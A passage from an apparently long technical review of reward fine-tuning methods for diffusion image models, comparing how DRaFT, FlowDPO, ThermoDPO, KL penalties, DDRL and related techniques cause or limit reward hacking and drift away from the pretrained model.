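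ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, scores the look-ahead estimate there, and differentiates through that single prediction. AlignProp and DRaFT backpropagate through the sampling chain. These methods learn quickly. DRaFT, for example, raised the Aesthetic Score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' reinforcement learning method.

### How the gradient gets around the filter

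Noise optimization and DRaFT both backpropagate the reward's gradient from the finished image through the sampler. Noise optimization backpropagates it to the input noise, so the gradient passes through the denoiser's Jacobian at every step. DRaFT sums the resulting gradients with respect to the denoiser's weights over the steps where those weights are used.

A step of the deterministic sampler has the form $x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\hat{x}_0(x_t;\theta)$, where the noise schedule sets $a_t$ and $b_t$. Leaving classifier-free guidance aside, the chain rule gives

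$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_t b_t \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0(x_t)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left[\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(a_s I + b_s \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0(x_s)}{\partial x_s}\right)\right]^{\!\top} \nabla r(x_0).$$

The square bracket contains the covariance filters of all steps after step $t$. For the last step, $t = 1$, the bracket is empty, so the gradient reaches the weights without passing through a filter. DRaFT-1 uses only the $t = 1$ term.

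In the two-direction Gaussian, suppose the denoiser's final layer adds a plain offset to the clean estimate. A DRaFT-1 step on that offset moves every image along $g = (1, 20)$, just as a pixel step does, whereas a noise step moves the image along $(1, 0.05)$. This is a worst case, because a real network can't adjust every direction equally easily, and a latent model's decoder still removes most possible grain.

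Fine-tuning also changes the sampler. Each weight update permanently affects every image, and the next gradient passes through the altered network. This removes a useful safeguard of frozen models, which turn typical noise into typical images. A tuned model can turn typical noise into images that the original model would almost never make.

DRaFT-1 computes its update at the last sampling step, but the update also changes the earlier steps because the network uses the same weights at every noise level. Clark and colleagues trained a model with DRaFT-1, then switched on its LoRA weights for only the last few sampling steps. The images hardly changed, and substantial differences appeared only when the LoRA weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

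Shorter backward passes also earned higher rewards. On the HPSv2 benchmark, Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 0.270, DRaFT-50 0.303, DRaFT-10 0.343 and DRaFT-1 0.347, with a peak of 0.350 at $K = 5$. The missing filter might explain some of this, since an optimizer can raise a reward faster when nothing damps its gradient. Clark and colleagues instead attribute the lower rewards of longer passes to exploding gradients. Clipping the gradients helped DRaFT-50 but didn't close the gap.

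### Collapse and texture in the early experiments

When Clark and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score on the 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not prevent the collapse. Rewarding differences between images restored some variety but lowered the score, and the pictures could become overly stylized.

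This kind of collapse can happen even when every image stays on the manifold. The original model could already produce attractive paintings of animals, and the tuned model produces little else. HPSv2 had a related effect, making images more colourful and less photorealistic. A model tuned on a mix of preference rewards sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

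Another reward, for images that JPEG compresses poorly, eventually produced high-frequency texture, as it had with DDPO, and an octopus gained extra arms along the way. In another test, the prompt named one animal and the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The tuned model kept the shape of the bear, dog or mouse but gave it cat-like textures. An attack on raw pixels would probably have produced invisible noise instead, which suggests that the model's knowledge of images still shaped the result, although it didn't prevent the classifier from being wrong.

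Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) show a more complete failure in *VARD*. After 500 steps of direct backpropagation without a KL penalty, the model produced texture-like noise when prompted for paintings of animals. In their comparisons, they tuned all the weights instead of LoRA matrices, which may have made the damage worse.

### Sharp rewards

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, trace such failures to the reward model. They compare reward hacking to an attack with adversarial perturbations. Their measure of sharpness is how far the reward can fall within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

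$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

When Stable Diffusion v1.5 was tuned for HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, two held-out scores. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the measurements follow the course of training. Any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions over that period will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

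Their remedy, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model alone and takes its gradient at a slightly worse image, the one reached by stepping a distance $\rho$ downhill. It makes a similar downhill step in the diffusion model's weights before computing the update. If $H$ is the matrix of the reward's second derivatives, the image step changes the gradient to

$$\nabla r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r}{\|\nabla r\|}\right) \approx \nabla r - \rho\, H\,\frac{\nabla r}{\|\nabla r\|} = \nabla\bigl(r - \rho\,\|\nabla r\|\bigr).$$

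To first order, the method penalizes points where the reward is steep. This steers the optimizer away from narrow spikes, but it can't correct a constant slope. In the two-direction Gaussian, the reward is linear, so $H = 0$ and the image step changes nothing.

The best value of $\rho$ was 0.01. The formula implies that this is the length of the step over a whole 512-by-512 image. If so, each pixel value typically changes by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than the smallest difference an image file can store. That would mean either that the reward's gradient varies over extremely short distances or that most of the benefit comes from the step in the weights.

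Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to several existing methods, always with HPSv2 as the reward. These are the scores on the HPSv2 benchmark's prompts:

| Method | HPS (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
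| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Every score improved with RSA-FT, including the optimized one. A method that only blocked exploitation would probably slow the rise of the optimized score, so RSA-FT may work partly by making the optimization more effective. The baselines also show little hacking on these measures, since only AlignProp's PickScore fell below the original model's. ReFL raised both held-out scores considerably, although people ranked its images low in the larger study by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues.

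Seventeen people compared images from the larger models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, tuned with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT versions for visual quality in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and method, and for faithfulness to the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim treat this as only supporting evidence because the study was small. It also compared tuned models only with each other, so it didn't measure how natural their images looked compared with the original models' images.

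### Different images at the same reward

A method that barely raises the reward will also barely change the images, so comparisons of drift are most informative when the methods reach the same reward. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison for their method, SQDF, in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. They treated the Aesthetic Score as a black box that each method could query only a limited number of times, and trained a substitute reward on the scores it returned. SEIKO, the main competitor, backpropagates the substitute's gradient through the sampler. Both methods include a KL penalty.

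| Method | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPS | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The Aesthetic Scores are nearly identical, but SEIKO's images matched their prompts far worse and varied less than half as much. The gap in ImageReward is several times larger than the variation between the three random seeds. A model can therefore reach a high Aesthetic Score without losing as much prompt alignment and diversity as SEIKO did.

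The path of the gradient may explain part of the difference. SQDF takes a noisy image from a store of earlier samples, applies one step of the tuned model to get $x_{t-1}$, and predicts the finished image with a consistency model $f$, a separate network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one. The reward part of its update is

$$\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_{t-1})}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla r,$$

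where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean of the tuned model's step. The middle factor is the Jacobian of a network that this training doesn't change, so the gradient still passes through a filter based on the original model. The protection weakens near the end of sampling, when $f$ has almost no noise left to remove and passes nearly everything.

SQDF also gives less weight to the reward at noisier steps. Without this discount, the Aesthetic Score eventually rose higher, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped sharply. Kang and colleagues say the discount helps because clean-image predictions are unreliable at high noise. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the discount weakened the optimization.

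VARD replaces the long backward pass with a value function, which predicts the final reward from a noisy image, as TDPO's critic does. At each step, the tuned model moves toward images with higher predicted value, while a KL penalty discourages it from departing from the original model's output. Dai and colleagues measured FID between images from the original and tuned models and found that, at a given reward, VARD's images stayed closest to the original model's. But VARD's main competitors, ReFL and DRaFT-1, had no KL penalty, so the comparison can't show how much the value function contributed.

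### Learning from pairs of images

Another family of methods never differentiates the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models, learns from pairs in which a person or a scorer has preferred a winner $x^w$ to a loser $x^l$. It starts from the ideal compromise between reward and prior. If the tuned model $\pi$ is the reward-tilted version of the pretrained model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then

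$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Suppose the winner is preferred with probability $\sigma(r(x^w) - r(x^l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The unknown $Z$ cancels, and the model can learn from the pairs directly by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)}\right).$$

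These probabilities are too expensive to compute for a flow-matching model, so FlowDPO substitutes prediction errors. With $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ as before, it measures how badly the network predicts the velocity:

$$\ell_\theta = \|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\varepsilon - x_0)\|^2.$$

Let $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ be the changes in this error since pretraining, for the winner and the loser. FlowDPO minimizes

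$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)}\right),$$

which rewards the network for predicting winners better and losers worse.

Han and colleagues point out that the exact DPO optimum only redistributes probability among images the pretrained model can already produce. In their view, a tuned model that produces other images violates the method's aim. FlowDPO uses a substitute for probability that doesn't preserve this guarantee.

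### When an update leaves the manifold

In symbols, their definition of manifold drift is that the tuned model's distribution $\mu_\theta$ has some of its support outside $\mathcal{M}_0$, the support of the pretrained model's distribution:

$$\mathrm{supp}(\mu_\theta) \not\subseteq \mathcal{M}_0.$$

Their main theorem on drift concerns a single training step. Let $F(\theta, z)$ be the image that weights $\theta$ produce from noise $z$, let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, and let $\Pi_N$ keep only the part of a movement that is normal to $\mathcal{M}_0$. For any loss $\mathcal{L}$, if

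$$\Pi_N\, D_\theta F(\theta_0, z)\bigl[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\bigr] \neq 0,$$

then every sufficiently small gradient step takes the image off $\mathcal{M}_0$.

In the proof, a step of size $\alpha$ moves the image in the normal direction by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. But two nearby points on a smooth surface differ in that direction by at most a multiple of their squared distance, which here is of order $\alpha^2$. So when $\alpha$ is small enough, the image has moved too far in the normal direction to still be on the surface.

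The theorem is correct, but it applies to any loss, including ordinary training on good images, so it reveals little about FlowDPO in particular. With thousands of normal directions, almost any update will have some normal component, and the theorem puts no lower limit on how far the image drifts. The theorem also has to assume an idealized model whose outputs form a thin surface, because the support of a real invertible sampler is the whole space, which has no normal directions.

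Training only on the winning image in each pair has a natural stopping point, where the network predicts those images as well as possible. FlowDPO also trains the network to increase its error on the losing image, and that error has no upper limit.

A simplified case shows where this leads. Suppose a winner and a loser could both have produced the same noisy point $x_t$. Their target velocities are $u^w = (x_t - x^w)/t$ and $u^l = (x_t - x^l)/t$, and the difference in error is

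$$\|v - u^w\|^2 - \|v - u^l\|^2 = -2\,v^\top(u^w - u^l) + \text{constant}.$$

The squared terms cancel, leaving a function that is linear in $v$ and has no minimum. Changing $v$ to decrease this function moves the look-ahead estimate, $x_t - t\,v$, in the direction $x^w - x^l$, from the loser toward the winner and beyond. FlowDPO's logarithm makes the gradient shrink as the gap between the errors grows, but never to zero. The gradient shrinks sooner when $\beta$ is large, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began.

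### The toy surface

The three-dimensional toy problem shows this overshoot. The two preferred bumps are about 1.2 high, and the dispreferred dip between them is about 0.9 deep. The line from the bottom of the dip to the top of a bump slopes upward, so a sample that continues past the top by a tenth of the line's length is still over the preferred region but about 0.3 above the surface, twice the allowed tolerance.

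Han and colleagues tuned the same pretrained model for 10,000 steps with each method:

| Method | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Training on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$, plus training on winners | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| ThermoDPO (weighted), $\beta = 1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% |

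FlowDPO at $\beta = 1$ produced the complete departure from the surface described earlier. At $\beta = 100$, it stayed on the surface but learned little. Training on winners alone did well at both learning the preference and staying on the surface, so learning the preference didn't require drift. χPO, a variant designed to resist overoptimization, reached 92.7% and 0% at $\beta = 1$.

The amount of drift depends on the surface. With $\beta = 1$, FlowDPO kept 28% of samples on a cylinder, 39% on a sphere, 59% on a plane and 63% on a saddle. A straight line between two points on a plane never leaves it, so overshoot along such lines can carry samples past the plane's edges but can't lift them off it. Errors in the network therefore probably contribute to the drift as well.

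### The ThermoDPO anchor

Han and colleagues propose ThermoDPO, which adds the winner's own prediction error to the FlowDPO loss. The version in their main experiments minimizes

$$\tau\log\!\left(1 + e^{(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)/\tau} + e^{(1-t)^2\,\ell^w_\theta/\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = t/\beta.$$

This is a smooth maximum of zero, the FlowDPO difference and the weighted winner error, so the loss can never fall below $(1-t)^2\ell^w_\theta$. FlowDPO can reduce its loss by predicting losers ever more badly, even while its predictions for winners get worse. ThermoDPO prevents this because its lower bound rises with the winner's error. The factor $(1-t)^2$ makes this bound strongest near the end of sampling.

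The cleanest guarantee belongs to an earlier version, which replaces this factor with an overall weight of $t^2$. Its loss on a winner satisfies

$$\text{loss} \ge t^2\ell^w_\theta = \|\hat{x}_0 - x^w\|^2 \ge \mathrm{dist}(\hat{x}_0, \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{data}})^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the look-ahead estimate from the noisy winner and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the data manifold. The last inequality holds simply because the winner is itself on the manifold. Ordinary training on winners gives the same bound, which concerns noisy copies of training images and not what the model generates from fresh noise. This version also did worse on the toy surface, with 81.7% of samples in the preferred region and 72.4% on the surface at $\beta = 1$. The weighted version has a looser bound that becomes useless at high noise.

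With the weighted version, the toy results hardly changed as $\beta$ went from 1 to 500. The winner's error probably dominates the loss at most noise levels, so the method mostly trains on winners. The preference term is probably active mainly at high noise, where the anchor is weak. Training on winners alone for 100,000 steps did even better, with 97.5% of samples in the preferred region and 96.5% on the surface, though ThermoDPO was trained for only 10,000 steps.

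The preference term makes a clear difference on real images. Han and colleagues used the pretrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts, then used an OCR program to choose one winner and one loser per prompt. They tuned the model on these pairs and tested it at a guidance strength of 4.5.

| Method | OCR (training target) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
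| Pretrained model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Training on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO plus training on winners | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| ThermoDPO (weighted) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved the text but lowered all three held-out scores. ThermoDPO improved all four measures, and its OCR score was well above that of training on winners alone. Training on winners alone still had the best held-out scores, so the choice between it and ThermoDPO depends on how much the text matters. In the small human comparison mentioned earlier, ThermoDPO generally won on visual quality, but the only judge was one of the paper's authors.

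### Is drift the root cause?

Han and colleagues call manifold drift a root cause of reward hacking. The toy problem supports this directly, since its surface has a known formula. The evidence for real images is indirect. Held-out scores fall and the pictures look worse, which drift would cause, but other faults could too.

Guidance strength is one possible factor. With both models at a strength of 2.0, FlowDPO scored higher than the pretrained model on HPSv3 (7.18 versus 5.38) and UniReward (2.97 versus 2.78). Its OCR score fell from 0.93 to 0.70 when guidance rose to 4.5. On a second model, FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, FlowDPO improved all four measures at a guidance strength of 1.0 but lowered the three held-out ones at the higher setting.

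Clark and colleagues found that ReFL scored about as well with or without guidance during training, and suggest that fine-tuning may compensate for its absence. If FlowDPO has a similar effect, adding full guidance would push images too far. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from how people sample from the tuned model. This can't explain all of it, because the pretrained Stable Diffusion model with guidance at 4.5 still had better held-out scores than FlowDPO at either setting.

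Drift also can't explain every kind of reward hacking, since a model can collapse to one attractive painting that the pretrained model could already generate. Han and colleagues themselves accept that leaving the pretrained manifold can help when the original model is weak.

They call OCR a "manifold-unaware" reward and PickScore a "manifold-aware" one, because PickScore responds to the whole image. Drift is harder to notice under PickScore, and they think drift can even help FlowDPO get a higher PickScore.

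The distinction is useful, but awareness is a matter of degree. HPS also scores whole images, yet it did little better than chance in the artifact test by Hong and colleagues. The claim about unnoticed drift is the hardest to check, since by this account neither the reward nor a casual viewer would detect it. Both of the paper's real-image experiments used OCR pairs for training, where drift is easiest to see.

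## Penalties that hold a fine-tuned model near its starting point

Policy gradients, reward gradients and preference pairs all change the denoiser, the network that would otherwise pull images back toward the pretraining data. The usual safeguard is to penalize the tuned model for departing from the pretrained one, most often with a KL divergence term.

### Computing the penalty

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models' final images exactly, because that would require each image's probability under both models. The divergence between their whole sampling runs is much easier. At each step, both models draw from a Gaussian with the same noise scale $\tau_t$, so only the means differ, and the divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\tau_t^2$. Adding up the steps gives

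$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\tau_t^2}\right].$$

The inequality holds because keeping only the last image of a run cannot increase the divergence. Each mean is the same linear function of the network's predicted noise, so every term is a multiple of $\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)-\hat\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2$. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) drops the multipliers and adds the plain sum of squared differences to DRaFT's objective. With a deterministic sampler, $\tau_t$ is zero and the formula no longer applies, so the plain sum is then a heuristic rather than a bound on the divergence.

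*Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that penalizing whole denoising runs has the same optimum as penalizing only final images. The ideal tuned model makes high-reward images more common but reaches each image by the same denoising paths as before, so the paths add nothing to the penalty. This equivalence is exact only if the starting noise carries no information about the final image, because the tuned model has to start from the same noise distribution as the pretrained one.

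### What an average leaves out

The penalty is an average over samples, so a rare defect costs little. Suppose the pretrained model produces some defect with probability $q$, the tuned model produces it with probability $p$, and nothing else changes. The divergence between their images is then

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If a defect goes from appearing in one image in a million to one in twenty, the divergence is 0.49. Shifting a Gaussian by one standard deviation in a single direction gives a divergence of 0.5, and hardly anyone would notice the change.

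A defect that appears in every image can still incur only a small penalty if the pretrained model sometimes produces it. If one in a thousand of the pretrained model's images has a blank white background, a model that always draws one has a divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gain of 0.07 would be enough to offset the penalty in the ideal objective.

The squared difference also doesn't depend on where in the image a change falls. A change of 0.05 in all 16,384 values of a Stable Diffusion code adds about as much to the sum as a change of 2 in ten of them. The small change might be invisible, while the concentrated one could distort an eye.

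### A proof of collapse, and two remedies

Jena and colleagues prove that without any penalty, reward hacking is inevitable. They assume that the optimizer can choose any distribution of images, that it maximizes expected reward and nothing else, and that the reward is not flat at its maximum. The result then follows from

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] \le \max_x r(x),$$

with equality only if every image drawn from $p$ attains the maximum. For each prompt, the optimal model therefore returns the single highest-scoring image, or some mixture of images that tie for first place.

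"Reward hacking" in this proof means a collapse in diversity. The proof also holds for a flawless reward, so it does not show that the image the model collapses to has artifacts. It does explain why Clark and colleagues could not prevent collapse by randomly disabling most of the aesthetic predictor's units. Averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward, which has its own maximum.

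Jena and colleagues tested the KL penalty by tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward and eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL's images looked best at a weight of 10. Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at such weights and did best at 0.1. The best weight can therefore differ between models by a factor of 100, and each trial took 32 GPU-hours.

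LoRA scaling is cheaper because it needs no retraining. It multiplies the weights added in fine-tuning by a factor between 0 and 1 when generating images. Jena and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on the distance between the weights. If $\theta^*$ is the tuned optimum and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss there, minimizing

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*) + a\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

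gives $\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (\theta^*-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})/(1+a)$, which is the scaled model. But $H$ comes from the reward's loss, so this penalty measures distance by how much the reward changes and contains no information about which images are plausible.

LoRA scaling tended to give a better trade-off between reward and diversity than the KL penalty when the reward was PickScore, but a worse one when it was HPSv2.

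### Slower hacking, or less of it?

A penalized model usually produces better-looking images than an unpenalized one after the same amount of training, but it has also gained less reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs at similar rewards and found that reward hacking looked much the same with or without a KL penalty. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the hacking takes. They give only a verbal description of this comparison, without measurements.

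The idealized training rounds described earlier show why this could happen. Without a penalty, they always give a model of the form $p_0 e^{s r}$, rescaled, and each round adds $\eta$ to the strength $s$. If the objective also includes a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ toward the original model, the best next step has the same form, with

$$s_{k+1} = \frac{s_k+\eta}{1+\beta\eta}.$$

With $\eta = \beta = 0.1$, the penalized run takes 70 rounds instead of 50 to reach $s = 5$, and it levels off at $s = 1/\beta = 10$. On the way, it passes through the same distributions as the unpenalized run, so in this ideal case, stopping the unpenalized run early would give the same result as the penalty.

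Real training doesn't follow the ideal path, so the penalty may still help. GARDO (He et al.) reports a nearly matched comparison using DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's velocity directly. Without a penalty, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, while its held-out HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, it took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90 on GenEval, and its HPSv3 score was 10.04. The extra 0.04 on GenEval may have been unusually damaging, but it is hard to attribute the whole HPSv3 gap to it.

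Liang and colleagues recommend optimizing several rewards together. When they trained on GenEval alone, the model often drew the requested objects but left out the background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes. Compared with training on each reward alone, joint training on GenEval, HPS and CLIP lowered the final GenEval score from 0.976 to 0.924 and HPS from 0.364 to 0.313. Joint training only delayed reward hacking, and they still advise stopping early.

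### Anchoring to real data

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the KL penalty can fail because it is computed on samples the tuned model generates. As training increases the reward, the tuned model produces noisy images of a kind the pretrained model rarely encountered in training, so the pretrained model's predictions for them are unreliable. The penalty measures only how much the two models' predictions differ, and since both models started with the same weights, they can make the same bad prediction without incurring a penalty.

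In one test, a video model was trained with $\beta = 0.1$, ten times the study's usual weight. The KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in later videos.

This supports their argument less strongly than it seems to, because a stable divergence can still be large. If almost every tuned video has a certain texture and the divergence is $K$, the pretrained model must produce that texture with a probability of at least about $e^{-K}$. With a divergence of 20, the pretrained model might produce it in only about one video in 500 million. The textures could therefore appear in tuned videos even if the penalty were computed perfectly.

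Another weakness comes from how the penalty is optimized. Flow-GRPO's loss computes the penalty on noisy images sampled from a recent version of the model and treats those images as fixed. Its gradient corrects the model's predictions on those images but doesn't account for how earlier steps led to them.

Ye and colleagues' method, DDRL, reverses the divergence. It computes $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ on noised real data, where it equals the ordinary denoising loss plus a constant. In theory, DDRL maximizes

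$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[-e^{-(r-b)/\beta}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta), \qquad b = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{data}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_\theta(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\mathrm{data}}/p_\theta = e^{-(r-b)/\beta}$. The optimum is therefore $p_{\mathrm{data}}\,e^{(r-b)/\beta}$, the reward-tilted distribution with the distribution of real data in place of the pretrained model's.

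The algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran replaces the exponential with GRPO's group advantages. With a plain reward, the optimum has the form $p_{\mathrm{data}}/(m - r/\beta)$ for some constant $m$, if such a solution exists. They warn that just swapping one divergence for the other gives the wrong optimum, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

The reversed divergence also penalizes rare artifacts less. If 5% of a model's outputs are garbage and the rest follow the data exactly, the divergence is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$, however bizarre the garbage is. DDRL's benefit more likely comes from continued training on real images, which keeps the denoiser accurate near the data. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues also needed such training to avoid grain in their large policy-gradient study.

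On images, DDRL did well even without real data. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using images from the original model as the anchor. They chose versions with similar OCR scores. In this comparison, DanceGRPO is Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty and with the same starting noise for every image of a prompt. The last column shows each method's share of wins against DDRL minus DDRL's share of wins.

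| Method | OCR (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward | Human vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.566 | 0.865 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 0.855 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0.865 | 1.14 | 0 |

DDRL scored about 0.02 lower in OCR and preserved both held-out scores. The table is also evidence against the strongest reading of Liang and colleagues' claim. Flow-GRPO did less damage than DanceGRPO at almost the same OCR score, probably because of its KL penalty, although its images were still simpler than the original model's.

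For text-to-video generation with a two-billion-parameter model, DDRL raised the reward from 0.41 to 0.60. DanceGRPO raised it to 0.72, while Flow-GRPO's penalty prevented any gain. Voters nonetheless preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 percentage points. The voting was blind, but about half of the 15 voters were authors of the paper. Voters preferred DDRL to the original model by a wider margin, 22.9 points, so DanceGRPO may still have improved on the original at that stage. After the models were trained for twice as long, voters preferred the original model to both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

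DDRL needs a suitable dataset, but it doesn't have to keep a copy of the pretrained model in memory. Its basic version roughly doubles the number of network evaluations in training. A second version computes the denoising loss only once per generated video, so it trains about as fast as a model without a penalty. This version scored slightly higher on text-to-video generation (0.636 against 0.627) and lower on animating a given image (0.143 against 0.180).

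### Using the original model for the early steps

The early sampling steps settle an image's composition and the late ones fill in details. Jena and colleagues argue that a penalty applied equally to every step is therefore wasteful, and that it also holds the model to the original style when people prefer another. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), blends the two models' scores during sampling:

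$$s_{\mathrm{AIG}}(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t) + \bigl(1-\gamma(t)\bigr)\,s_\theta(x_t).$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the original model lays out the picture and the tuned model finishes it. Users can adjust $\gamma$ without retraining, but most steps require running both networks, which nearly doubles the computation needed to generate an image.

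With PickScore as the reward, AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than the KL penalty or LoRA scaling. The margin was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG's image quality to plain DRaFT's. The study didn't include the KL penalty or LoRA scaling.

AIG relies on the assumption that a high-reward image lies close to the one the original model has begun to generate. Jena and colleagues accept that this is usually true of style but may not be for the number or arrangement of objects. The method also leaves the last steps unconstrained, when fine texture forms and little denoising remains to remove it. On prompts for photographs, AIG kept more of DRaFT's cartoonish look than LoRA scaling did, and its CLIP score was slightly lower.

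Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, switch from one model to the other at a fixed step, so only one network runs at a time. With a model tuned by ordinary ReFL, this worked well only if the tuned model handled at least half of the 40 steps. They attribute this to ReFL training on images that the tuned model generated from the first step, so the model learns to increase the reward in the early steps.

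Their training method, ImageReFL, starts from real photographs instead. It adds noise to a photograph, lets the model denoise it, and backpropagates the reward through the final step. It also includes the ordinary denoising loss, and every fourth update is a standard ReFL update. The tuned model then needs only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL. These are the SDXL results with HPSv2.1 as the reward, where FID measures the distance from real photographs:

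| Method | HPSv2.1 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 45.3 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 42.2 |
| ReFL, switching models | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 29.0 |
| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 31.7 |

ImageReFL scored 6% lower than ReFL on HPS but had the best held-out scores and a much lower FID. Switching models alone gave an even lower FID, so the original model's early steps probably account for most of that improvement. The comparison leaves out the untuned model, so we can't tell how much ReFL reduced naturalness or how much of that loss ImageReFL recovered.

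Twenty people compared images from ImageReFL and ReFL in four settings. In three settings, they found ImageReFL's images more attractive in 69% to 73% of comparisons, but the figure was only 46% for Stable Diffusion v1.5 tuned on HPS. ImageReFL requires users to store two sets of weights, and Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward can still introduce artifacts.

### When the pretrained model is the weak point

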